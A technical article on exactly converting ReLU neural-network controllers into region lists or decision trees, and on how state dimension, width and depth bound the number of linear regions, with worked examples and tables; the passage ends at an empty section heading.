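# How state dimension, width and depth limit the exact conversion of neural network controllers

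## What does it mean to convert a ReLU controller exactly?

A controller is a rule that maps a machine's condition to its next action. Engineers describe the condition with a list of n numbers called the state. For a cart that has to keep a pole upright, the four numbers are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A state-feedback controller uses only the current state x, so a function u(x) describes it completely. The machine and controller form a closed loop, in which the state determines the action and the action helps determine the next state.

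Engineers traditionally wrote u(x) as a formula and proved that the loop was stable, meaning that it returns to its resting point after a disturbance. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperlyve* that engineers now increasingly train neural networks as controllers. These controllers can perform excellently but still misbehave unexpectedly, and their stability is much harder to prove. Exact conversion is one way to recover such proofs. It works for ReLU networks, a common kind, because a ReLU network divides the state space into flat-sided regions and applies one simple formula in each. Conversion lists these regions and their formulas, so that a verifier (a program that tries to prove a property for every state in some set) can handle one region at a time.

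### From a neuron to a region

A ReLU network passes the state through L hidden layers of w neurons each, N neurons in all. Each hidden neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). The neuron is on when z is above 0 and off otherwise. The output layer computes the same kind of sum but does not apply the max.

The first hidden layer takes the state itself as input, so the states where a neuron's z = 0 form a line if n = 2, a plane if n = 3, and in general a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the state space. *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks* (Robinson, Rasheed and San, 2019) describes each neuron as bisecting the input space along this switching hyperplane. The neuron outputs z on one side and 0 on the other.

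A small network that Orfanos and Lelis (2023) work through in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* shows what follows from this. It has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, and three hidden neurons:

- z₁ = −2.7x₀ − 0.8x₁ − 0.4
- z₂ = 0.2x₀ + 2x₁ + 0.6
- z₃ = x₀ − 0.1x₁ + 1.2

The output is −2·max(0, z₁) − 2.4·max(0, z₂) + 1.2·max(0, z₃) + 1.4. At the input (0.5, −0.5), z₁, z₂ and z₃ are −1.35, −0.30 and 1.75, so only the third neuron is on. The list (off, off, on) is the network's activation pattern at that input. Once we know the pattern, we can remove the max from the formula. The first two terms are zero and the third is 1.2·z₃, so the output simplifies to 1.2x₀ − 0.12x₁ + 2.84, which equals 3.5 at this input. A weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant is called an affine function.

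The same affine formula holds at every other input with the same pattern. These are the inputs that satisfy z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 and z₃ ≥ 0, which are linear inequalities in x₀ and x₁. They form a polyhedron, called the pattern's region.

The inequality z₃ ≥ 0 is redundant, because the minimum of z₃ over the wedge where z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 is about 1.17. The region therefore has two flat sides, or facets, and across each lies a neighbouring region in which one neuron has switched. Finding that minimum is a linear program (LP), which minimises a linear function under linear inequalities. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, run a test of this kind on each inequality to find the ones that bound a region. Since z₃ is always positive when the other two neurons are off, no input turns all three off, and only seven of the eight possible on/off patterns occur.

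Depth changes less than one might expect. Fix which first-layer neurons are on, and their outputs are affine in x. The sums in the second layer are then affine in x as well, and the argument repeats up to the output. In matrix form, with Wᵢ and bᵢ for the weights and constants of layer i and Dᵢ for a diagonal matrix holding 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off, a network with two hidden layers computes

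u = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

For a fixed pattern, every D is constant and the expression reduces to u = Cx + d. Stopping the product at a given layer gives that layer's sums, and hence one inequality per hidden neuron, N in all. Depth does change the shape of the boundaries. A second-layer neuron receives a different affine function on each side of a first-layer hyperplane, so its boundary bends where it crosses that hyperplane, as Robinson and colleagues illustrate. Within each region the boundary is straight, and regions are polyhedra at every depth.

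### A list or a tree

One of the two formats for a converted controller is a list of regions. For each region k, Vincent and Schwager store a matrix Aₖ and vector bₖ that define the polyhedron Aₖx ≤ bₖ, and a matrix Cₖ and vector dₖ that give the control law u = Cₖx + dₖ on it. A function in this form is a piecewise-affine map. Evaluating it means finding the polyhedron that contains x and applying its control law.

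The other format is an oblique decision tree. Each inner node compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold and sends x left or right, and each leaf holds an affine law. The tree is called oblique because its cuts may run at any angle, whereas an ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time. The tree for |x₀ − x₁|, an example from *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023), needs one test, the sign of x₀ − x₁, and two leaves.

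Orfanos and Lelis build a tree with one level per hidden neuron. Each node tests whether its neuron's z, written in terms of the original inputs, exceeds 0. If it does, the later layers receive the neuron's formula on the right branch. Otherwise, they receive zero on the left branch. Each path from root to leaf therefore corresponds to an activation pattern. Followed literally, the method produces 2^N leaves for N hidden neurons, including leaves for patterns that no input can produce.

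Many controllers choose from a small set of actions instead of returning a number. Such a network has one output per action, and the controller takes the action with the largest output (argmax). The tree then needs more tests below the hidden-neuron tests to compare outputs two at a time until it finds the largest.

### A three-leaf example

*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, one hidden neuron and three outputs. The hidden neuron's sum is x₁, so x₀ has no effect. The three outputs are 0.001, 0 and max(0, x₁), and ties go to the lowest-numbered action.

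The algorithm starts at the root with all possible states and solves LPs to check whether some turn the neuron on and others turn it off. Both kinds exist, so the root tests x₁ > 0.

For x₁ ≤ 0 the outputs are 0.001, 0 and 0. Output 1 is always the largest, so this branch ends in a leaf with action 1. For x₁ > 0 the outputs are 0.001, 0 and x₁. No hidden neuron is left to split on, but either output 1 or output 3 can be the largest, so a second test checks whether x₁ > 0.001. The tree chooses action 3 if it is and action 1 otherwise. The finished tree has three leaves and agrees with the network at every input, including ties.

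This tree could be smaller. Two of its leaves hold action 1, and the single test x₁ > 0.001 would give the same actions. Suppose the network controls the car in Mountain Car, a benchmark in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. If x₁ is the velocity and actions 1 to 3 are push left, idle and push right, the controller amounts to "push left unless already moving right". Orfanos and Lelis got nearly the same rule when they trained a one-neuron network on a version of that task with continuous actions.

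Chang and colleagues call their decision trees "soft", which is misleading because every input follows one path to one leaf. Soft trees usually pass each test through a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and some versions blend the outputs of all the leaves. Chang and colleagues' trees also use a sigmoid, but they compare its value with 0.5, which is equivalent to checking whether its argument exceeds 0.

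### What a verifier gains

In the three-leaf example, the tree is simpler than the network to encode for a solver that handles logical formulas with arithmetic, because its formula contains only the input and the action. The network's formula also needs a variable for the hidden neuron's output and an either-or clause stating that this output is 0 or x₁. A larger network needs such a variable and clause for every hidden neuron, and a proof about T time steps needs T copies of each.

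Other proofs also use the list of regions and their affine laws. Because an affine law maps a polyhedron to a polyhedron, Vincent and Schwager can compute exactly where a set of states can go, one region at a time, and build up sets that the system never leaves. If the machine's dynamics are piecewise affine, the closed loop is too. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) treats such a loop as a ReLU network and searches for a proof that it is stable.

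A common stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every trajectory. Yarbrough and colleagues use a second ReLU network as this function. Its gradient is constant on each of its regions, so the hard part of the check is to show that the dot product of that gradient and the dynamics stays negative. If the dynamics are also piecewise affine, this takes one linear program (LP) per region. The same structure helps with barrier certificates, which are functions that prove a system stays out of an unsafe set. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) covers this case.

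### Exact, and four ways of counting

An exact conversion produces a controller that returns the same action as the network at every input. Chang and colleagues and Orfanos and Lelis each prove this for their trees by showing, layer by layer, that the formulas along a path equal the values inside the network. A tree trained to imitate a network, as in the 2018 method VIPER, has no such guarantee, so a proof about the tree may not hold for the network. Orfanos and Lelis also propose cutting off every branch that the controller never visited during test runs. The resulting tree may perform just as well, but it is an approximation. Software implementations can also be slightly inexact. For instance, the algorithm of Yarbrough and colleagues skips any cell too thin to hold a ball of a set tiny radius.

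Papers report the size of a conversion in at least four ways, and the numbers can differ a lot for the same network. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use, and several small errors in earlier papers caused by confusing them. One of its example networks has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computes max(−x₁, min(0, −x₀)).

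With N = 6 there are 2^6 = 64 possible patterns, but only seven occur. Two of these occur only on half-lines where x₁ = 0, because one neuron's input is x₁, another's is −x₁, and both are off only when x₁ = 0. The other five each occur on a full-dimensional polyhedron. From here on, "region" means a full-dimensional polyhedron whose inputs share a pattern, so this network has five regions. The function has only three distinct affine pieces, 0, −x₀ and −x₁, because three of the five regions share the formula −x₁. The union of those three regions has an inward corner at the origin, so they cannot be merged into one polyhedron, and the shortest list of polyhedra has four entries.

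A tree that drops only the branches no input can reach has one leaf for each activation pattern that occurs, including patterns that occur only on a half-line. An argmax output adds more splits.

| Network | Possible patterns (2^N) | Patterns that occur | Regions | Distinct affine pieces | Leaves of the pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hidden neurons, 1 output | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 hidden neurons, 1 output | 64 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
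| 1 hidden neuron, 3 outputs with argmax | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

These counts cover the whole plane. For larger networks, researchers usually count only within a bounded set of states called an input box, so a count is hard to interpret without knowing the box.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) includes a theorem that the graph of any ReLU network is a union of polyhedra, one for each of the 2^N patterns, many of them empty, with a single affine map on each. Every ReLU controller can therefore be converted exactly to a finite list and a finite tree, whatever its n, w and L. Conversion can fail only because the list is too long to store or use, or takes too long to compute. Both the length and the computing time increase with n, w and L. People who try conversion commonly report success with two to six state variables and failure with more, and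 the question is whether the number of state variables is what stops them.

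## How many regions can a network have at most?

A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N regions, one for each activation pattern. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) starts from this bound, which is far too high to be useful for a controller. For two layers of 64 neurons, it is 2^128, or about 3×10^38. Most of those patterns cannot occur when the network has only a few inputs. The three-neuron network of the previous section had only seven of its eight possible patterns because three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, and the gap between patterns and pieces widens quickly as neurons are added.

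### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer of w neurons, each neuron contributes one hyperplane, and these hyperplanes cut the n-dimensional state space into regions. Let R(w, n) be the largest possible number of regions. Adding the hyperplanes one at a time gives a formula for R(w, n).

In the plane (n = 2), one line creates two pieces. A second line can cross the first at one point, which divides the new line into two parts. Each part splits an existing piece in two, so there are now four pieces. A third line can cross the first two at different points, which divides it into three parts and raises the count to seven. Each new line adds one piece for every part the earlier lines divide it into.

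The same argument works in any dimension. A new hyperplane is itself a flat space of n − 1 dimensions, and the w − 1 older hyperplanes cut it into at most R(w−1, n−1) parts. Each part splits one existing piece, so

R(w, n) = R(w−1, n) + R(w−1, n−1).

With no hyperplanes there is one piece, and a space of dimension zero is a single point that nothing can cut, so R(0, n) = R(w, 0) = 1. The solution is

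R(w, n) = C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, n),

where C(w, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of w. It satisfies the recurrence because C(w, k) = C(w−1, k) + C(w−1, k−1), the rule that builds Pascal's triangle. For three lines in the plane it gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit the formula to Thomas Zaslavsky, who published it in 1975. The count reaches R(w, n) exactly when the hyperplanes are in general position, which in the plane means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2024), in *On the number of regions of piecewise linear neural networks*, note that randomly placed hyperplanes are almost surely in general position. For one hidden layer, R(w, n) is therefore the typical count over the whole state space as well as the maximum.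 Restricting the input to a box can only lower the count, because some pieces may lie entirely outside the box.

If n is at least w, the sum includes every C(w, k) and equals 2^w, so every pattern can occur. If n is much smaller than w, the last term dominates and R(w, n) is roughly w^n/n!. The number of state variables is then the exponent. For a layer of 64 neurons the maximum is:

| State variables (n) | Most regions, one layer of 64 | Effect of doubling the layer to 128 |
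|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,081 | × 4 |
| 4 | 679,121 | × 16 |
| 6 | 83,278,001 (about 8.3×10^7) | × 68 |
| 8 | 5,130,659,561 (about 5.1×10^9) | × 298 |

Going from two state variables to three multiplies the maximum by 21, and going from seven to eight multiplies it by 7. The growth is steep, but there is no sudden jump at six variables or at any other number. Width matters more as n rises. Doubling the layer's width multiplies the maximum by four at n = 2 and by about 300 at n = 8.

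### The product bound for deeper networks

Inside one region of the first layer, each second-layer neuron contributes at most one hyperplane. Together these neurons cut the region into at most R(w, n) pieces. There are at most R(w, n) first-layer regions, so two layers make at most R(w, n)² regions, and L layers make at most

R(w, n)^L.

This is the product bound, which grows like w^(nL) for fixed n and L. *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (Hinz and van de Geer, 2020) credits Raghu and colleagues (2017) with the growth rate and Montúfar (2017) with the explicit product. If the layers have different widths, each has its own factor. If a layer has fewer neurons than the state has variables, its width replaces n in all later factors, because a layer of three neurons passes on only three numbers. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (Su and Liu, 2026)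 calls the narrowest width so far the effective dimension.

For two layers of 64 neurons and four state variables, the product bound is 679,121², or about 4.6×10^11. To reach it, the boundary of every second-layer neuron would have to pass through every first-layer region. This is conceivable because the boundaries bend at each first-layer hyperplane, whereas a straight hyperplane could never pass through every region. Showing that a network can come close to the bound would require a construction.

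### Folding the state space

Montúfar and colleagues built such a network in their 2014 paper. Each group of neurons takes a single state variable x as input. A group of three computes max(0, x), max(0, 2x − 2) and max(0, 2x − 4), and the next layer adds the first and third and subtracts the second. The result rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 as x goes from 1 to 2, and rises to 1 again as x goes from 2 to 3. Three intervals of x therefore map onto the interval from 0 to 1. Any function the later layers compute on that interval is repeated three times in x, with the middle copy reversed.

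With n state variables, a layer of w neurons splits into n groups of p neurons, where p is w/n rounded down. The layer folds each variable p times, so p^n cubes in the state space land on the same cube. All layers but the last do this, and the last layer cuts the final cube into R(w, n) pieces. When the network is unfolded, it has at least

p^(n(L−1)) · R(w, n)

regions. For two state variables and two layers of six neurons, p is 3. Nine squares fold onto one, and six lines cut that square into 22 pieces, which makes 198 regions. One layer with the same 12 neurons makes at most 79.

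In the original fold, all three neurons in a group are off for x below 0, so this whole half-line maps to a single value and no later layer can divide it. Serra and colleagues improved the construction by giving every piece a nonzero slope, so that p neurons make p + 1 copies instead of p. Their version needs at least 3n neurons per layer. In the example, it gives 16 copies of 22 pieces, or 352 regions, against a product bound of 22² = 484. For a single input, the construction meets the upper bound, so the maximum is exactly (w + 1)^L when each layer has at least three neurons.

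The next table applies these results to 128 neurons, either in one layer or in two layers of 64. "At least" is the count from the improved construction, and "at most" is the product bound.

| State variables (n) | One layer of 128, maximum | Two layers of 64, at least | Two layers of 64, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,257 | 2.3×10^6 | 4.3×10^6 |
| 4 | 1.1×10^7 | 5.7×10^10 | 4.6×10^11 |
| 6 | 5.7×10^9 | 1.5×10^14 | 6.9×10^15 |
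| 8 | 1.5×10^12 | 2.2×10^17 | 2.6×10^19 |

The maximum for two layers is known to within a factor of two at n = 2 and a factor of about 120 at n = 8. More generally, Hinz and van de Geer report that, as the layers widen, the ratio of the product bound to Montúfar's original construction approaches a limit of at most e^(n(L−1)). This limit does not depend on w, so both bounds, and therefore the maximum for ReLU networks, grow as w^(nL).

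These extreme networks keep their regions under any small enough change in the weights because, as Montúfar and colleagues observe, each region has positive volume. A random draw of weights therefore has a nonzero chance of producing as many regions, though they add that the chance may be very small. Typical deep networks have far fewer regions than the maximum.

### What switched-off neurons cost

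The product bound assumes that the second layer can cut every first-layer region into the same number of pieces. Serra and colleagues tightened it by tracking how many neurons are on in each region.

If only k first-layer neurons are on in a region, the second layer receives k numbers that vary with the state and zeros from the rest. Its hyperplanes can cut the region only along directions in which those k numbers change, so they make no more pieces than they would in k-dimensional space. If k is 1, the second-layer hyperplanes are all parallel, and w of them make at most w + 1 slabs. If k is 0, the second layer receives only constants and cannot cut the region. Later layers can also cut the region along at most k independent directions, because that number never rises from one layer to the next.

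To turn this into a bound, one needs to know how many regions have a given number of neurons off. There are C(w, j) ways to choose j neurons to be off, so at most C(w, j) regions have exactly j off. The first layer makes at most R(w, n) regions in all. The worst case therefore has one region with every neuron on, w regions with one neuron off, C(w, 2) regions with two off, and so on up to n off. For two layers of equal width with n ≤ w, the bound is the sum over j from 0 to n of

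C(w, j) · R(w, min(n, w − j)).

For more layers the same step repeats, starting each time from the number of dimensions that is left. With n = 4 and two layers of six neurons, the calculation is:

| First-layer neurons off (j) | Regions, at most | Dimensions left | Pieces per region, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 57 | 57 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 57 | 342 |
| 2 | 15 | 4 | 57 | 855 |
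| 3 | 20 | 3 | 42 | 840 |
| 4 | 15 | 2 | 22 | 330 |
| All | 57 | | | 2,424 |

The product bound is 3,249 because it assumes 57 pieces in each of the 57 regions. The difference comes entirely from the 35 regions where three or four neurons are off.

For most controllers, the Serra bound is no tighter than the product bound. Hinz and van de Geer showed that if all layers have the same width w, and w is at least n, the Serra bound is tighter only when w is less than 2n. As the table shows, the worst case has at most n neurons off, so if w is 2n or more, at least n neurons remain on and no dimension is lost. A controller with layers of 64 neurons and up to eight state variables is far above this threshold, so the two bounds are equal.

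Hinz and van de Geer also found a closed formula for layers of equal width, which reproduces the 2,424. For deep networks that are narrow compared with their input, it shows that the bound's growth rate per layer stops rising with n once n exceeds w/2. For layers of four neurons and n = 4, the product bound is 16^L, while the Serra bound grows like 11^L. With four layers, the two bounds are 65,536 and 16,645.

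The loss of dimension occurs only with neurons that output exactly zero when off. A leaky ReLU, a common variant, instead multiplies negative values of z by a small slope, so the output of an off neuron still varies. Goujon and colleagues, who extended the product bound to every piecewise-linear activation function, note that the bound therefore suits leaky ReLU networks better than ReLU networks. Their version also covers neurons with more than two linear pieces. A neuron with three pieces, such as flat, sloped, then flat, puts two parallel hyperplanes into the space instead of one. For 64 such neurons and n = 4, the one-layer maximum rises from 679,121 to about 10.5 million.

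### Twelve neurons arranged four ways

A network with 12 hidden neurons is enough to test whether depth always raises the maximum number of regions. The table shows the Serra bound for 12 neurons in one, two, three or four equal layers. For one layer, the bound is the exact maximum.

| Arrangement | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 12 | 13 | 79 | 794 | 4,096 |
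| Two layers of 6 | 49 | 484 | 2,424 | 2,510 |
| Three layers of 4 | 125 | 1,331 | 1,634 | 1,634 |
| Four layers of 3 | 256 | 1,024 | 1,028 | 1,028 |

The depth that maximises the bound falls as the number of inputs n rises, from four layers at n = 1 to three at n = 2, two at n = 4 and one at n = 12. Serra and colleagues found the same pattern for 60 neurons arranged in one to six layers.

When a network has six neurons in its first layer, whether a seventh adds more regions there or in a second layer depends on the state dimension n. At n = 2, the six first-layer neurons give six lines, which make at most 22 regions. A seventh line in the same layer crosses each of the others at most once, so it adds at most seven regions. A neuron in a second layer can add up to 22, because its boundary bends at the first-layer lines and can pass through every region. At n = 4, the second layer's advantage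 is smaller, with up to 57 new regions against 42. At n = 12, the six hyperplanes can make all 64 possible regions, and a seventh hyperplane can cut every one of them without bending. A second-layer neuron can cut at most 63, because its input is constant in the region where all six first-layer neurons are off.

So depth helps when the space has few dimensions, because a straight hyperplane then misses most regions. When the space has many dimensions, a straight hyperplane misses almost none, and depth only loses regions, through switched-off neurons. At n = 12, one layer of 12 neurons reaches the full 2^12 = 4,096 regions, while two layers of six reach 2,510, which is exactly R(12, 6), the number of pieces that 12 hyperplanes make in six dimensions. Serra and colleagues prove that, for any two layers no wider than the input, the maximum is given by the formula for one layer with the same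 total number of neurons, with n replaced by the width of the first layer. They also prove that if n is at least the total number of neurons, the maximum for several layers of equal width is strictly lower than for one layer with the same number of neurons, and the ratio goes to zero as layers are added.

For two or more layers, the table gives upper bounds, and the true maxima may be lower. For two layers of six with n = 2, the maximum is between 352 and 484, well above the 79 for one layer of 12. A network with more inputs can give the extra ones zero weight, so 352 regions are also possible at n = 3, where one layer of 12 reaches only 299. At n = 4 these results don't settle which arrangement allows more regions, because the two-layer maximum is between 352 and 2,424 and the one-layer maximum is 794. From n = 7 onwards one layer allows more, because its maximum is at least 3,302 and the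 two-layer upper bound stays at 2,510. With leaky ReLU neurons this reversal does not appear in the bounds, since the product bound for two layers of six at n = 12 is 64 × 64 = 4,096, the same as for one layer.

The order of the layers also affects the bound. At n = 4, a layer of eight neurons followed by a layer of four has a Serra bound of 2,608. If the layer of four comes first, the bound is 794, the same as for a single layer of 12. One neuron followed by eleven has at most 13 regions for any n, because the first neuron reduces the whole state to one number. The eleven later neurons can cut that number's range into at most 12 intervals, and the region where the first neuron is off adds one more. Serra and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect, and they saw a similar asymmetry when they counted the regions of small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits.

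A controller with two to eight state variables and layers of 64 neurons has a small input and wide layers, so adding a layer greatly increases the maximum number of regions.

### Counting weights instead of neurons

The apparent advantage of depth depends on whether one compares networks with the same number of neurons or the same number of weights. The comparisons so far hold the number of neurons fixed, but two adjacent layers of w neurons need w² weights between them, so deep networks have many more weights per neuron than shallow ones.

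Su and Liu instead hold the number of weights and constants fixed to compare ReLU networks with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a function for each connection rather than a single weight. They show that the maximum number of regions of a ReLU network with L hidden layers and at most Λ weights and constants grows as Λ^(n⌈L/2⌉), where ⌈L/2⌉ is L/2 rounded up. The exponent is therefore n for both one and two layers. In a two-layer network with equal widths, w is about the square root of Λ, so w^(2n) becomes Λ^n. A single layer reaches the same rate because its width can grow in proportion to Λ.

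A controller with four inputs, one output and two layers of 64 neurons has 4,545 weights and constants. A one-layer network with about the same number could have 757 neurons and at most about 1.4×10^10 regions. The two-layer network's maximum is between 5.7×10^10 and 4.6×10^11, which is 4 to 34 times as large. When both networks had 128 neurons, its maximum was at least 5,000 times as large. The second layer still helps, but much of its advantage at equal neuron count comes from its extra weights.

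Input dimension behaves differently. It stands in the exponent whether one counts neurons or weights, and at any depth.

### The size of the decision tree

The tree that Chang and colleagues build obeys a bound of the same form. The pruned tree tests the first-layer neurons before any others, so the nodes at which those tests end correspond to pieces of a hyperplane arrangement, and there are at most R(w, n) of them. Below each of these nodes, the second-layer tests create at most R(w, n) more branches, and so on through the L hidden layers. For a controller that chooses among m actions, at most m − 1 comparisons of outputs follow on any path. The tree has at most

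R(w, n)^L · 2^(m−1)

leaves, and fewer than twice as many nodes. Their proof counts only full-dimensional regions, but the ceiling also covers the tree's extra leaves for thinner sets of states, because Hinz and van de Geer prove the product bound for every pattern that occurs.

Chang and colleagues converted a Mountain Car controller with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three actions. Its tree can have at most 529² × 4 leaves, or about 1.1 million. A tree that splits on every neuron would have 2^64 leaves, about 1.8×10^19, before comparing any outputs. One of their cart-pole controllers has four inputs, two hidden layers of eight neurons and two actions. Its tree can have at most 163² × 2 = 53,138 leaves, compared with 131,072 without pruning. The reduction is much smaller here because each layer has only two neurons per input.

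Chang and colleagues stress that the size of their tree grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer, and they contrast this with earlier conversions whose worst case grows exponentially with width. The claim is correct. If n, L and m are constants, R(w, n) grows no faster than w^n, and the bound grows as w^(nL), which is a polynomial in w. But the degree of that polynomial is the number of state variables times the number of hidden layers. (In their compact formula the exponent is larger, because they count the input and output layers as well, but their product has one factor for each hidden layer.)

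The degree is 4 for the Mountain Car controller and 8 for the cart and pole with two hidden layers. For eight state variables and three hidden layers it is 24, and doubling the width can then multiply the ceiling by nearly 17 million. The ceiling is polynomial in width only when the number of state variables and the number of layers are fixed, because both are in the exponent.

No algorithm can remove this exponent for every network. If a controller returns a number, an exact tree needs at least one leaf for each connected affine piece of the function, and the folding construction produces a number of pieces that grows as w^(nL). Trees for controllers that choose among a few actions can be smaller, because neighbouring regions often share an action, as in the three-leaf example in the previous section.

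Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, reach a similar result for verification. For a network with one hidden layer, they list the regions of the hyperplane arrangement and solve an LP on each region for each property. The running time is polynomial in the number of neurons and exponential in the number of inputs. They extend this result to a deeper architecture, the two-level lattice network, whose weights directly give the affine functions it computes. An ordinary deep network can compute exponentially many affine functions for its size, so rewriting it as a lattice network may make it exponentially larger, and the polynomial bound would then apply to the larger network.

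Their result fits with an older proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. That proof turns a logical formula into a network with one input per variable, so its hard cases need many inputs. With a fixed number of inputs and one hidden layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

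## How many regions do networks have in practice?

The networks that come close to the worst-case bounds need specially built weights. In the folding construction, neurons have to switch at exact places so that the copies line up, and any error carries over into later layers. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) demonstrates this fragility with a one-input network by Matus Telgarsky that computes a sawtooth with 2^k teeth from 3k + 4 neurons. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and constants sharply reduced the number of pieces. Every region survives a small enough change, as Montúfar and colleagues point out, but noise of 0.1 is too large for this network.

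A network of any size has a single region if all its weights and constants are zero, so the state dimension n, width w and depth L determine only a range for the number of regions. For four state variables and two layers of 64 neurons, the minimum is one and the maximum is between 10^10 and 10^12. Estimating where a typical network falls in this range requires an assumption about how its weights are chosen. Hanin and Rolnick assume that the weights are random, as they are at the start of training, and calculate the average number of regions.

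### The argument for one input

When the input x of a single-input network moves along an interval of length ℓ, a new region can begin only where some neuron switches on or off. The number of regions is therefore at most one more than the number of switches.

A neuron's z equals g(x) − b, where g(x) is the weighted sum of its inputs and −b is its constant. The neuron switches each time g crosses b. In the first layer, g is a straight line, so it crosses b at most once. In later layers, g adds up outputs that have kinks, so it can zigzag and cross b many times.

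Suppose b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and g passes back and forth 100 times between the heights 0 and 0.01. The neuron switches 100 times if b is below 0.01, which happens with probability 0.01, and otherwise never switches. The average is one switch, the same as for a straight line that climbs from 0 to 1. The average depends on the total distance g travels up and down, however often it turns. If the average steepness of g is at most G, that distance is at most G·ℓ on average. If the probability density of b is also at most D at every height, the average number of switches is at most D·G·ℓ.

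Adding up all N neurons gives

average number of regions ≤ 1 + N·D·G·ℓ.

Hanin and Rolnick also prove a lower bound of the same form for the usual random starting weights, so the average count grows in proportion to N. This also holds along any fixed line through a state space with more variables.

This result contradicts the common intuition that each layer multiplies the number of pieces by some factor above one. Such growth would require a typical neuron in a late layer to switch inside most of the pieces the earlier layers made. Its g would have to be very steep, or its b would have to sit inside a narrow band that g crosses repeatedly. The folding networks have both properties, because folding an interval p times in each layer multiplies the steepness by p per layer, and the builder places every threshold where it is needed.

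### From one input to n

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) extends the bound to any number of inputs by counting the corners of regions. With n inputs, each neuron switches on or off along a hyperplane that may bend, and n such surfaces typically meet at isolated points, which are corners of regions. Within the box, every region has at least one corner, though some corners lie on the sides of the box, where fewer than n surfaces have to meet. At most 2^n regions share a corner where n surfaces meet, because each of the n neurons is either on or off nearby. A limit on the number of corners therefore also limits the number of regions.

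There are C(N, n) ways to choose the n neurons that meet, which is roughly N^n/n! when N is much larger than n. For each choice, the argument about steepness and thresholds limits the average number of meeting points in the box. The limit is proportional to the box's volume, B^n for a box of side B. The result is

average number of regions in the box ≤ (T·B)^n · N^n/n!,

where T depends only on G and D. The theorem requires N to be at least n and B to exceed a minimum size that also depends on G and D.

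The factor N^n/n! depends on the architecture, while (T·B)^n depends on the scale of the weights and the size of the box. For one hidden layer, N^n/n! is close to R(N, n), the exact count over the whole state space. Hanin and Rolnick argue, without a full proof, that deep random networks have about as many regions in total as shallow ones with the same N. N^n/n! is therefore a natural estimate of the number of regions an ordinary network has in a box large enough to contain most of them.

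For two layers of 64 neurons and four state variables, the estimate is 1.1×10^7, and the product bound is about 41,000 times larger. With eight state variables, the estimate is 1.8×10^12 and the bound is 2.6×10^19. The estimate is somewhat too high when N is not much larger than n, and R(N, n) is the better formula in that case.

Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for almost all weights, two different regions have different affine control laws unless every neuron in some layer is off. Shared laws therefore do little to make a long list of regions easier to handle.

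### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs four conditions on the random weights and constants:

1. The weights have a joint probability density, which rules out exact coincidences such as two weights that are always equal.
2. Any group of constants also has a density, even when all the weights and the other constants are known.
3. At every input, the steepness of every neuron's z has limited averages: for every m, the average of its m-th power is at most G^m.
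4. For any k neurons, the joint density of their constants, given everything else, is at most D^k.

The network must also be feed-forward, with no weight shared between connections. The theorem is stated for networks with one output, but it also applies to controllers with several, because the hidden neurons' patterns do not depend on the outputs.

The third and fourth conditions decide how large the bound is. Each starting weight usually has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. Hanin and Rolnick show that, for layers of equal width, G then stays below a constant times e^(c·L/w), where c is another constant. The fourth condition fails if all the neurons' constants (biases) start at exactly zero, as is common. For this case, they prove that setting the biases to zero never raises the total number of regions. The regions of such a network are cones with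 their tips at the origin.

### How depth enters

Depth affects the bound only through N = w·L and the factor T. Its effect through T depends on the ratio L/w, which is 1/32 for two layers of 64 neurons and 2 for ten layers of five. This effect should be small for the wide, shallow networks common in control.

Hanin and Rolnick also give an informal reason why each layer should contribute equally. With the usual starting weights, z is equally steep on average in every layer. Within any region made by the earlier layers, the typical direction and position of a neuron's boundary do not depend on the neuron's depth. A neuron in the third layer therefore cuts about as many regions as one in the first.

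A random one-layer network almost surely has R(w, n) regions, but the number in a deeper network varies between draws of the weights. A bound on the average number doesn't rule out an occasional network with far more regions.

### What the theorem does not cover

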